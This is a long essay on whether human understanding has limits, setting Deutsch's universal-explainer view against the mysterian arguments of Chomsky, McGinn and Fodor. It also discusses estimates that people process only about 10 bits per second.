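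The comparison is a good reason to think that explaining reaches much further than evolution does. But it doesn't show that explaining reaches everything, because a method that can jump over one kind of gap may be unable to jump others.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch is fairly open about how much of this he is assuming. In a passage that appears in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, though he allows that there may be intermediate levels of universality. But consciousness, explanation and the rest all seem to have arrived in humans in one jump, and he knows of no plausible argument that any of them can exist without the others, so he "tentatively" assumes that they can't.

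Number systems show what a jump to universality might be like. Roman numerals run out of convenient letters for large enough numbers, but people can write every whole number with ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place. Perhaps the human ability to explain is universal in the same way. However, the ten digits are universal only for whole numbers. Writing a half exactly takes a fraction bar or a decimal point, and even a decimal point is not enough for the square root of 2, whose digits never end or repeat. If explaining is similar, people may have made the jump for only one class of explanations and have no way of seeing that there is another.

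The historical record doesn't settle whether humans became universal explainers in one jump. If they did, it is odd that they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch's 2019 essay argues that the ability to explain evolved because it helped people preserve knowledge. On this account, early humans had to understand one another's behaviour in order to copy it, and their cultures punished anyone who tried something new. This is possible, but a slow growth in the ability itself would have left much the same record of stone tools.

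One commenter in the online discussion objected that working out a value of the Ackermann function by rote is nothing like understanding it. Another said that as a small child he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any computing operation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a step he couldn't have worked it out again. The reply to the Ackermann objection was that it misreads Deutsch, who distinguishes universal computing from universal explaining and writes about levels of universality between them.

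That reply is fair, but if explainers and universal computers are different, the results about universal computers no longer support the claim about explainers, and that claim needs support of its own. The commenter who had raised the Ackermann function recognized this. He wrote that if there is something people can't think of, they can't think of it, and the most they can do is notice that they are confused.

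Legg's theorem about predictors makes the gap between running a program and finding it precise. Given enough paper and the program behind a sequence it can never learn to predict, a brain could run that program, but barring an extraordinarily lucky guess it would never find the program for itself. Even if nobody ever meets such a sequence, universal hardware alone can't guarantee that people can find every pattern, so a defender of Deutsch has to explain why explanations in the real world are different.

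Ben Chugg makes a similar point about artificial neural networks in The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*. A theorem guarantees that for any function there is a network that approximates it as closely as one likes. People wrongly infer from this that neural networks can do anything. The network may have to be exponentially large, and the theorem guarantees only that it exists. Similarly, a universal computer could run a program for creating any explanation, but that doesn't mean anyone has that program in their head. Deutsch can answer that people do create explanations, so some such program must be there and must fit, but how general it is remains an open question.

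### Would a limit be supernatural?

Deutsch also has an argument that doesn't depend on computers. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in his book that this amounts to saying the world can't be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural. He argued that someone who accepts a realm only superhumans can explain has no good reason to reject myths such as that of Persephone, which the ancient Greeks used to explain the seasons.

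As stated, this argument is circular. Rees suggests that some things have good explanations that humans can't grasp. That would make the world inexplicable only if humans could grasp every explanation, which is the point in dispute.

Deutsch gave Patel a better version of the argument. Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch said that his view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong, but that each particular claim of insolubility is a bad explanation. Anyone can say that people will never explain consciousness, just as anyone could say that a humanoid robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is now reciting a prepared script. Someone who calls a thing impossible needs to say why, as mathematicians can when they prove a statement undecidable.

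This is a sensible reason to keep working on any given problem. It is weaker evidence that people can solve every problem, because Chaitin's theorem implies that even if many explanations were too long, it would be hard to prove that any one of them was.

Some critics think the idea of the universal explainer is too well protected from evidence. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, an essay on Substack, argues that the idea predicts that only persons will ever achieve open-ended explanation, and that its defenders wrongly treat this empirical claim as philosophy when asked for a test. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* relies on a similar prediction when it claims that persons invent explanations while large language models only remix their training data. But Deutsch uses the word "people" for anything that can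 create explanatory knowledge, human or artificial. If a language model began to do so, he could call it a person, and no result could refute the prediction. A fairer test would be to look for an explanation that some machine or alien could use successfully but no human could follow, even with every aid and centuries of study. Finding one would count heavily against Deutsch.

### What Deutsch concedes

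Deutsch says people can run any program, but only within limits of time and memory. He and Patel can have only a limited number of conversations, he said, because both will probably be dead in a hundred years. Nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. A computer inside the universe also couldn't simulate the whole of it, because it would lack the memory and would have to simulate itself as well. Deutsch thinks people understand universality only when they separate these limits from limits on what a machine can compute at all.

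He said that if the laws of physics turned out to contain a function that no computer can work out, physicists would write it into their equations as $f(x)$ and carry on. They couldn't calculate its values, so they could predict less, but they could still understand the function's properties, and through them the physical world.

The halting problem shows how this could work. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if program number $x$ eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. This defines $f$ completely. Mathematicians understand it rather well, since they can work out its value for many programs and prove that no single program gives all of its values. But if a law of physics contained $f$, physicists who knew the law exactly would still be unable to find out what it implied in some cases. Deutsch is right that this isn't ignorance of the law, but it does seem to be a small failure of understanding if understanding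 includes being able to apply an explanation to new cases.

Patel also raised the possibility that the universe is finite, so that the matter within reach could only ever do a limited amount of computing. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, so it makes little sense to speculate about their final form, but he guessed that there is no such limit. If there is one, he said, it comes from the initial conditions of the universe and not from human brains, and people can still choose whether to use the computing available to them for mathematics or for music.

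The choice Deutsch describes is like choosing which film to put on a disc. That freedom is real, and it is enough for most purposes. But a finite universe has a limited supply of notebooks, so "any explanation" has to become "any explanation that fits in the universe". Every other mind would face the same limit, so Deutsch could still say that people are at no disadvantage, but he could no longer say that they can understand every explanation.

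### Literacy surveys and twins

Patel doubted that the theory fits actual people. By his figures, 21 to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level in the National Adult Literacy Survey, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said that people who can't read a licence could, in principle, understand quantum computers. Brain damage prevents this in some people, but if the figure is 24%, he said, the cause is "definitely" not hardware. He compared them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives, who had to migrate a couple of generations ago, soon spoke languages they had never wanted to speak. He thought people who can't read a licence are in effect living in a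 different culture and would have to learn much of another one before they could understand quantum computers.

Patel then asked why people would choose to be bad at tests and settle for lower pay. He said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on two different days. Skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, which means that one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of how adults treat a child, perhaps between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, might determine IQ, and that this treatment might depend on something identical twins share. Patel found it odd that parents could all respond to a trait that researchers had failed to identify. Deutsch said that parents take in a great deal about their children without knowing it.

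Two years later he told Ravikant, more simply, that people who look alike get similar treatment. He added that genes can have unexpected effects. A baby with better pattern-matching hardware may play with blocks so much that its worried parents send it out to the garden, and another baby becomes the mathematician.

Patel seems to have the stronger argument here. Deutsch admitted that the software theory does not really explain the twin results, though he said the same of the hardware theory. His appeal to an unknown kind of treatment at an unspecified stage is the sort of account he criticises elsewhere, since he could change the details at will. His suggestion about looks is at least testable, because if it is right, unrelated people who look alike should also have similar scores.

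But Deutsch could concede the point with little damage to his argument. Twin studies measure how differences in test scores arise, and those differences could come from speed and memory, which he already accepts as limits on what people do. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* uses the comparison with machines to argue that two computers can both be universal while one is far more capable in practice. A slow enough learner might never reach quantum computing in eighty years, but nobody has been able to observe whether the same person would reach it in eight hundred.

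### Horgan and quantum mechanics

The science journalist John Horgan liked *The Beginning of Infinity* but thought its central hope was delusional. In the Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he argued that Rees's view is more scientific than Deutsch's, because humans are animals that evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

People can play chess, though they didn't evolve to do that either. Deutsch also argues that evolution would have favoured understanding, because early humans couldn't copy one another's skills without it. If he is right, the ability to explain began as a way of making fires and clothes and turned out to work on other things. Horgan would need a reason to think that this ability stops working at a particular point.

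Horgan thought he had one in quantum mechanics. Most physicists, he wrote, accept the theory because it predicts experimental results extremely well, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense under the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Few other physicists find this compelling, and Horgan asked whether an explanation that convinces almost nobody is really an explanation. He considered string theory even worse, since he had spent decades asking physicists what a string is and never got a satisfactory answer.

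Deutsch blames the disagreement on the physics profession. He told Patel that theoretical physics became rigid in the 1920s and hasn't fully recovered. Otherwise, he said, physicists might have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. That is hard to check, but a century of disagreement is also weak evidence that no human could ever resolve it, and the number of physicists who accept an interpretation of quantum mechanics doesn't settle whether it is correct.

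Horgan's example of quantum mechanics counts against the view that the brain's capacity is the limit. The theory's basic rules fit on a page or two, and students learn to calculate with them in about a year. In *Opening Paragraphs*, the start of his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch argues that understanding depends on having the right concepts and theories rather than on knowing many facts, which is why astronomers can understand the motions of the planets without memorising the observations. Physicists who find quantum mechanics baffling have enough memory to hold it, so if something in the brain is stopping them from understanding it, more memory probably would not help.

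## The case that the limit lies in how the brain is built

If physicists have plenty of memory for quantum mechanics and still find it baffling, the difficulty may be the kind of concept it requires. Several philosophers, whose critics call them mysterians, think that a brain's design determines which kinds of concept it can form. Even a short explanation would be beyond people if it required a kind of concept their brains can't form.

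The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed a version of this in the 1970s, when he distinguished problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they can't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) called the existence of mysteries a truism, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why the mind should be different. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only sometimes, using sophisticated instruments.

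In his December 2013 lecture *What Can We Understand?*, Chomsky borrowed the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that the mind allows only a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". Countless hypotheses fit any set of observations, so a scientist who had to consider all of them would make no progress. But a mind that ignores most hypotheses may ignore a correct one. Chomsky expects the mind to limit questions in the same way, so people may be unable even to ask some of the right ones.

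He used this against Deutsch's claim that progress is unbounded. The search for better explanations may well be infinite, he wrote, but something infinite can still have limits, as English is infinite and doesn't include Greek. Similarly, someone who could think only of even numbers could keep thinking of new ones forever without ever thinking of 3.

The logic is right, but Greek is an awkward example, because translators can put most of what a Greek says into English. Chomsky's example also misses a distinction that the philosopher Michael Vlerick draws in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (2017). He argues that people may be unable to use some ways of representing the world, even if they can understand every part of it in some other way. Alien physicists might have a theory of the electron that no human could understand, while human physicists had a good one of their own. So there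 are probably thoughts that people can't have, but something is a real mystery only if one of those thoughts is the only way to explain it.

### The same brain with more memory

Chomsky's example of a mystery for another species is a prime-number maze, which rats can't learn however much training they get. Suppose the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and left at all the others. A person who knows what a prime number is needs to remember only that rule. A rat with ten times the memory might memorise a much longer stretch of turns, but it still wouldn't know which way to go at the first junction after that stretch.

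A very simple device shows that a limit of this kind can be exact. The device has two switches and a lamp. It gives each switch a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and lights the lamp if the total is above a threshold $t$. The task is to light the lamp when exactly one switch is on. When both are off, the total is 0 and the lamp must stay dark, so $t$ can't be negative. Each switch must light the lamp on its own, so the weights $a$ and $b$ must both be greater than $t$. But then

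$$a + b > 2t \ge t$$

and the lamp also lights when both switches are on. With more memory, the device could store its weights to a million decimal places, and it would still fail. Three such devices can do the task easily if two of them feed their outputs into the third.

McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* argues that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, they will not be able to solve the problem of how the brain produces consciousness, so long as they base their concepts of the world on perception and introspection. He thought the solution was probably simpler than many theories people have already mastered, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language. He attributed the difficulty to "not the size of the problem but its type", so measuring how much information a brain can hold would neither support nor undermine his view.

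### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. Such a mind might notice that heating a gas raises its pressure and wonder why. It would never find out, because molecules are too small to see and so it couldn't form the idea of them, even though they are real.

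His argument has three steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. People are cognitively closed to that property.
3. Consciousness is therefore not miraculous. It only seems so to people, because they can't grasp the explanation.

McGinn supports the first step by comparing consciousness with life. He reasons that living things came from lifeless matter without a miracle, so a natural explanation must exist, whether or not people can find it. He thinks the same must be true of consciousness, since brain states plainly cause conscious ones.

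The second step needs the most support. People might look for the property by introspection or by studying the brain. Through introspection, a person is aware of pain, but not of how pain depends on nerve cells. McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, and understanding the theory would require understanding what those experiences are like. But people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so they can't understand the theory.

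This depends on what a theory has to convey. A person blind from birth can learn how the eye distinguishes red light from green, and why some people confuse the two, without learning what red looks like. If a theory of consciousness could be like that, people might understand why a bat's brain produces one experience and not another without being able to imagine either. McGinn would say that such a theory leaves out what it should explain.

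The other route is to study the brain. McGinn points out that the senses present things laid out in space, and he doubts that anything people could see in a brain would make it clear why the brain is conscious. He accepts that science describes many things nobody can see, but he thinks people form concepts of them by extending what they do see, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. He argues that physical observations of the brain need only physical explanations, so a scientist who starts from them will never reach the property that explains consciousness.

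This is the weakest part of the argument. The wave function in quantum mechanics is nothing like a small version of anything visible, yet physicists thought of it. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, accuses McGinn of naive empiricism, and the charge seems fair here. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either perception or introspection, and that a mind that formed all its concepts the same way might solve the problem easily. People already have that ability for numbers, so he needs a reason why they couldn't apply it to the brain. He also considers introspection and brain research mostly separately. But a researcher can record a volunteer's brain while the volunteer describes their experience, so the observations to be explained include experience.

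The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) defended a more general claim, which he called "epistemic boundedness". He argued that the mind's own makeup limits the kinds of problems people can solve, and so what they can know. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he thought this was true of every finite mind, evolved or not, because the structure of any such mind restricts what it can represent, and he considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent.

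But a fixed structure need not be very restrictive. A universal computer has a fixed structure, and Fodor is right that such a structure has a limit. It can't solve the halting problem, but neither can any other computer. Fodor's claim therefore doesn't show whether any other possible mind could understand more than people can.

Fodor was also less sure than McGinn that consciousness has a natural explanation which people can't grasp. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's essays in the London Review of Books, he asked how an explanation that only God could understand differs from no explanation at all. He also wrote that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way", and that these may be the same thing. They are different for the device with the lamp. A brain that isn't smart enough might need more memory or time, while one that is smart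 in the wrong way needs rewiring.

### What the comparison with apes supports

Martin Rees makes a much simpler argument. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), written for a collection of ideas that scientists would like to retire, he proposed giving up the belief that every scientific problem will eventually be solved. He thought the human intellect might "hit the buffers", though not soon in most fields. *Universe may make monkeys of us all*, in the Irish Times, reports a Dublin lecture in which he made the quantum-theory comparison that Deutsch criticised, with monkeys in place of chimpanzees.

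Rees doesn't say what the monkey lacks. It might be capacity, since even a chimpanzee's brain is only about a third the size of a human one. But size alone can't be the explanation, because an elephant's brain is more than three times the size of a human one, and elephants don't understand physics either. Size could still be part of the explanation. Comparing species can't rule that out, because their brains differ in both size and organisation.

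Chomsky has better evidence for a difference in design. He quotes Laura-Ann Petitto, the main investigator in a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim. She wrote that even after years of training, a chimpanzee will use its label for "apple" to refer to eating apples, the place where someone keeps them and the knife that cut one. Young children distinguish these from their first words. Petitto concluded that chimpanzees don't really have names for things, only a loose collection of associations. A chimpanzee that could remember ten times as many labels would presumably use them in the same way.

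A third possibility is that humans have crossed a threshold. Rees seems to believe this too. In his Reith Lectures, as Gizmodo quoted them, he called self-awareness and language "a qualitative leap" that allowed culture and then science to develop. Boudry and his co-authors compare the leap to the difference between an adding machine and a universal computer. An adding machine's inability to play chess is no reason to think a computer can't. If other animals are like adding machines, their failure to understand physics is very weak evidence of what people will fail to understand.

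The evidence about chimpanzees fits a threshold between their minds and ours at least as well as it fits an ordinary difference in design, and a threshold would make Rees's comparison much weaker. The comparison would still matter, because there may be another threshold above the human level. Deutsch allowed for intermediate levels of universality, but his argument requires the human level to be the last one, and evidence about apes can't support that claim.

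### Understanding the question

Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, recalls a public debate in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with other animals, pointing out that they can't even understand the questions. A dog will never work out whether there is a largest prime number, but it will never wonder about it either. People can put the question into words, discuss it and replace it with a better one. Boudry doubts that there could be a question people understand perfectly well but can never answer.

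McGinn had already described a mind in that position, one that can only copy its perceptions. It knows that the pressure of a gas needs explaining but can't explain it. People have been in the same position, at least for a while. Greek geometers asked how to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. They understood the question, but nobody could prove that no such method exists until 1837, when Pierre Wantzel did so with algebra that the Greeks didn't have.

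So understanding a question doesn't mean having the concepts needed to answer it. But the Greeks' question gave later mathematicians something to work on, and they eventually found the concepts. Dennett wrote that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has started the process that might answer it. This is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't guarantee success. Dennett's argument also doesn't cover Chomsky's other kind of mystery, in which people can't ask the right question. Boudry replies that nobody can say anything about such questions, including that they will never be answered.

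### Representing a theory and finding it intuitive

Boudry and colleagues think that mysterians confuse two possible limits on understanding. The first, which they call representational closure, is being unable to form any accurate theory of some part of the world. The second, imaginative closure, is having an accurate theory but being unable to make intuitive sense of it.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as they picture a cube, but its properties are easy to work out. Sliding a square out of its plane makes a cube, which has twice as many corners as the square, or 8. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract and doubles the number of corners again, to 16. The tesseract has 32 edges, with 12 from the cube's starting position, 12 from its final position and 8 traced by its corners as they move. Someone who can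 work this out can also explain why the answer is right and extend it to five dimensions, so it is hard to see what they fail to understand, apart from what a tesseract looks like.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case because it baffles people, even though its accurate predictions show that they don't suffer from representational closure there. Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn and Chomsky would call the quantum world closed to humans. If they would, closure is compatible with a successful science of the subject, and a science of consciousness could succeed too. If they wouldn't, bafflement about consciousness is only weak evidence of closure.

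Boudry and colleagues also doubt that intuition has a fixed limit. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physics students start by trusting the mathematics, but experts can often tell what sort of result to expect before they calculate it. Metaphors can also build on other metaphors. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which Isaac Newton had explained by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. If there is a limit, they expect understanding to get gradually harder rather than stop at a definite point.

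In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans could never conceive of curved space-time, because evolution has prepared them only for medium-sized objects at low speeds. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. The example is a good answer to the argument that people can't understand something merely because their ancestors had no need to. It is weaker evidence that people can understand everything, because any subject they couldn't understand would not appear among examples of successful understanding.

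### The defenders' answer

Chomsky's history of physics contains an answer to Boudry and colleagues. Galileo and his successors thought that people understood a thing only if they could explain it as a machine, with parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, physicists got used to the absurdity without ever removing it, and lowered their aim from an intelligible world to intelligible theories about the world. An accurate theory of consciousness might therefore succeed by this lower standard, as Newton's theory did, and still leave consciousness a mystery by Galileo's.

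*The limits of neuroscience*, an essay by Mark Humphries in The Transmitter, considers a similar outcome, in which researchers obtain everything they need to understand the brain but are still unable to understand it. They might still predict its behaviour well enough to repair it, just as a fisherman can predict the tides without knowing what causes them.

Newton's case supports Chomsky less than it first appears to. Newton could state the law of gravity and apply it to the Moon and the tides, but he couldn't say why masses attract. In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity partly explained why. It also removed action at a distance, since a mass affects the space-time next to it and changes spread no faster than light. Chomsky could reply that curved space-time isn't a machine either, so Galileo's standard remains unmet. But the standard then looks more like a preference for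 one type of explanation than a test of understanding.

Boudry and colleagues complain that McGinn argues from confusion, as when he writes that the head "spins in theoretical disarray", to the conclusion that people can't find the theory. McGinn can answer more directly that his 1989 argument is about representational closure, because it concerns which concepts people can form. But the complaint does succeed against one step, where he infers that nothing visible in the brain could explain consciousness because he can't imagine seeing anything there that would stop it from seeming mysterious.

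### Whether anyone could show that a problem is closed

Complete descriptions of the two-switch device and its task made it possible to prove that the device can't do the task. Boudry and colleagues argue that for a similar proof, McGinn would need to know as much about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't match. He would also have to show that no combination of tools, including ones nobody has invented yet, could help. They think this makes his position paradoxical, because he would have to know more about consciousness than he says anyone can.

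It isn't quite a paradox. Wantzel proved that a compass and ruler can't trisect every angle without having to trisect one himself, but he needed a complete list of the moves those tools allow. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people form concepts. McGinn lists only perception and introspection, which leaves out mathematics. Chomsky hopes that experiments could help find the boundary between problems and mysteries. They could presumably show which ideas come easily to people, but action at a distance didn't come easily to Newton, and later physicists used it routinely.

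A long record of failure to solve a problem would not prove that the limit lies in how the brain is built. McGinn calls such a record suggestive but hardly conclusive, and Fodor notes that problems that seem hopeless sometimes change completely when somebody has a good idea.

The most persuasive evidence would come from another kind of mind that had solved the problem and couldn't teach people the solution. This evidence would be stronger if the solution were short, because people might fail to understand a trillion-page solution for lack of memory or time. If they had studied a one-page solution for centuries and still couldn't use it, the design of their brains would be a much more likely cause.

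## How many bits a person handles and remembers

How long an explanation a person can absorb depends partly on how fast people take in information and how much of it they keep. Researchers' estimates of both are surprisingly small. People seem to act on about 10 bits per second and to remember about a billion bits over a lifetime. The connections between brain cells may have room for several hundred thousand times that lifetime total.

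### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister calculated the figure of 10 bits per second from measurements made over most of a century. For each task, they counted the results a person could have produced, took the logarithm to get bits, and divided by the time. Each task has a right answer, which determines which actions count as distinct.

Their typist produces ten characters a second at about one bit each. Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. That is close to $2^{10}$, or ten bits. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that their fingers aren't the main limit.

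Twenty Questions gives a similar figure for a task that needs no movement. If the guesser usually wins, the other player can apparently choose among about $2^{20}$ things, or a million. Choosing takes a few seconds, and 20 bits in three seconds is about 7 bits per second. This is probably too high, because people must choose elephants more often than door hinges, and an uneven choice carries less information.

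Blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions make it possible to time perception separately from movement. The contestant studies a scrambled cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so the contestant has to take in about 65 bits. A recent record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is roughly 12 bits per second, and turned the faces for about 7 seconds. These similar times suggest that the hands are not much slower than the eyes.

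Memory contests require people to retain information for longer. The 2018 record-holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards looked at it for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about $2^{226}$ possible orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits, in this case at nearly 18 bits per second. For random binary digits, the record is 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

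In the 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman measured reaction times in a much simpler task. Hick's volunteers watched a set of two to ten lamps and pressed the key that matched the one that lit up. Going from two lamps to four slowed them by about as much as going from four to eight, because each doubling adds one bit to the choice. In Hyman's version, people handled about 5 bits per second.

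Other experiments give similar figures. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, they estimated that people can select and prioritise information at 3 to 4 bits per second. A 2026 study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, reports roughly 5 to 6 bits per second for pointing with a computer mouse.

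Some estimates are well above 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, though they say the speech figure still includes some redundancy. In a 1956 experiment, viewers saw sixteen line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If each name is one of about a thousand common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names from a half-second view make 40 bits per second.

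Some of the arithmetic is also imprecise. For the video game Tetris, Zheng and Meister allow 36 equally likely placements for a piece and three or four pieces a second. That should give 16 to 21 bits per second, not the 7 they report. These problems matter little to a comparison between 10 bits per second and a billion, but "about 10" means somewhere between 3 and 50.

The rate at which a person handles information also isn't constant. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) note that the evidence for a constant rate came from simple choices between a few options. They had people follow a moving target and separated the predictable part of the movement from the corrections people made when something surprised them. The rate of information in the corrections rose as the task got harder. People may therefore often work below their limit, but this result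 doesn't suggest that the limit is thousands of bits per second.

### The gap between the senses and behaviour

The eye can carry information far faster than a person can act on it. Most everyday vision depends on the cones, the light-sensitive cells that work in good light. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has about 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives a capacity of

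$$20 \times \log_2(100^2) \approx 270 \text{ bits per second.}$$

The roughly 6 million cones in one eye produce about $1.6 \times 10^9$ bits per second, enough to fill a DVD in 24 seconds. Zheng and Meister round this down to $10^9$ and divide it by 10 bits per second to get a ratio of $10^8$, which they suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of figures to compare. The figure for the cones is the most they could carry if bright, fast-changing light drove each one independently. In a real scene, neighbouring points look much alike and most hardly change from one moment to the next. The optic nerve, which carries the signal from the eye to the brain, has a capacity of only about $10^8$ bits per second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality YouTube stream at about 8 million bits per second.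 A screen fills only part of a person's view, but if such a stream is nearly enough for human vision, the gap that still needs explaining is closer to a factor of a million.

Zheng and Meister call the common feeling of taking in far more than 10 bits per second an illusion. People feel this way because everything in view looks sharp and colourful at once. Anyone can check the illusion by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the letters several words away. The whole scene seems detailed because people find detail wherever they point their eyes.

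They also consider an artist who draws whole cities from memory after a helicopter flight. Suppose he drew 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles. Each building would carry about 10 bits, for a total of about 10,000 bits. Over a 45-minute flight, that is about 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister go through several explanations for the slowness and find none that accounts for it:

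- **Unreliable neurons.** The brain might need to average over many noisy cells. But a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, sends about 2 bits with each electrical pulse and fires a few times a second. That comes to about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person.
- **Spare copies.** The brain might duplicate cells in case some die. But a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in one part of their view, so there doesn't seem to be a spare.
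- **Evolution.** The first animals with brains probably used them to steer towards food. An animal is only ever in one place and can only go one way, so it needed to make one decision at a time. If human thought reuses the same machinery, it may have inherited the restriction.
- **A central bottleneck.** Many psychologists think the senses compete for some limited resource in the brain. Nobody has identified it. A simulated circuit that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do needs only 2,000 neurons.

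Zheng and Meister think much of the gap arises because the brain does many things at once in the early stages of processing but only one thing at a time later on. The eye sends about a million signals in parallel, but even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. A fruit fly uses fewer than 200,000 neurons to fly, court and fight, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister guess that these neurons are busy switching between brief tasks, such as the 45 involved in making a cup of tea.

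If they are right, people are slow because of how the brain is organised, since it seems to have plenty of neurons. This somewhat supports philosophers who think design matters more than capacity. But doing one thing at a time only slows thinking. For McGinn and Chomsky to be right, the brain's design would have to prevent some thoughts altogether.

### Signals for walking and standing

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister hadn't counted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience*. Cook (2026), in *On the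 molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, cites the reply as an example of the resistance that Zheng and Meister expected.

Zheng and Meister could answer that they already allow for such fast signals. In their account, an "outer brain" handles the senses and muscles at very high rates, while an "inner brain" makes decisions using a few bits at a time. A person who trips adjusts dozens of muscles while deciding almost nothing. But Zheng and Meister also write that the limit of 10 bits per second applies to human behaviour in general, including motor function, and Sauerbrei's objection seems to succeed against that broader claim. The limit would then cover only what people do deliberately, which is the part that matters for understanding an explanation.

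The rate for the whole body would be higher, but it is hard to say by how much. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, offers a rough estimate of 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This is too high for walking because it treats every position as independent. A knee that is half bent now will be close to half bent a tenth of a second later, and one leg's position largely determines the other's. Just as an English letter carries much less information than it would if letters were independent and equally likely, a walking body must carry much less than 465 bits per second, though it could still carry more than 10.

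### Thinking and reporting

Counting the results a person could produce doesn't measure the work of producing them. Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 24 in their head. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so the answer carries just under 10 bits. If finding it takes 20 seconds, the throughput is about half a bit per second. This count leaves out the work of finding that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, remembering one result while finding the other, and adding them to get 408. Similarly, a mathematician can spend a year finding out whether a conjecture is true and report the result in one bit.

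Counting the intermediate steps as well wouldn't solve the problem. Once someone has chosen the numbers to multiply, both the steps and the answer follow, so in Shannon's sense they contain no new information. Throughput measures how quickly people's actions can reflect things that an observer couldn't have predicted. Working out the consequences of something already known is a different activity, and a person can do a great deal of it at a throughput near zero. (Comparing the brain's internal work with a computer's requires estimates in FLOPS, which are a separate matter.)

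Zheng and Meister think the slowness applies to thought itself. They suggest that people feel their inner life is much richer than anything they can express because, in the next second, a person could have any of about 1,000 thoughts. All of them seem to be there at once, but the person will have only one. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion, after Elon Musk, who wants his company Neuralink to connect brains directly to computers because he thinks fingers are too slow. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

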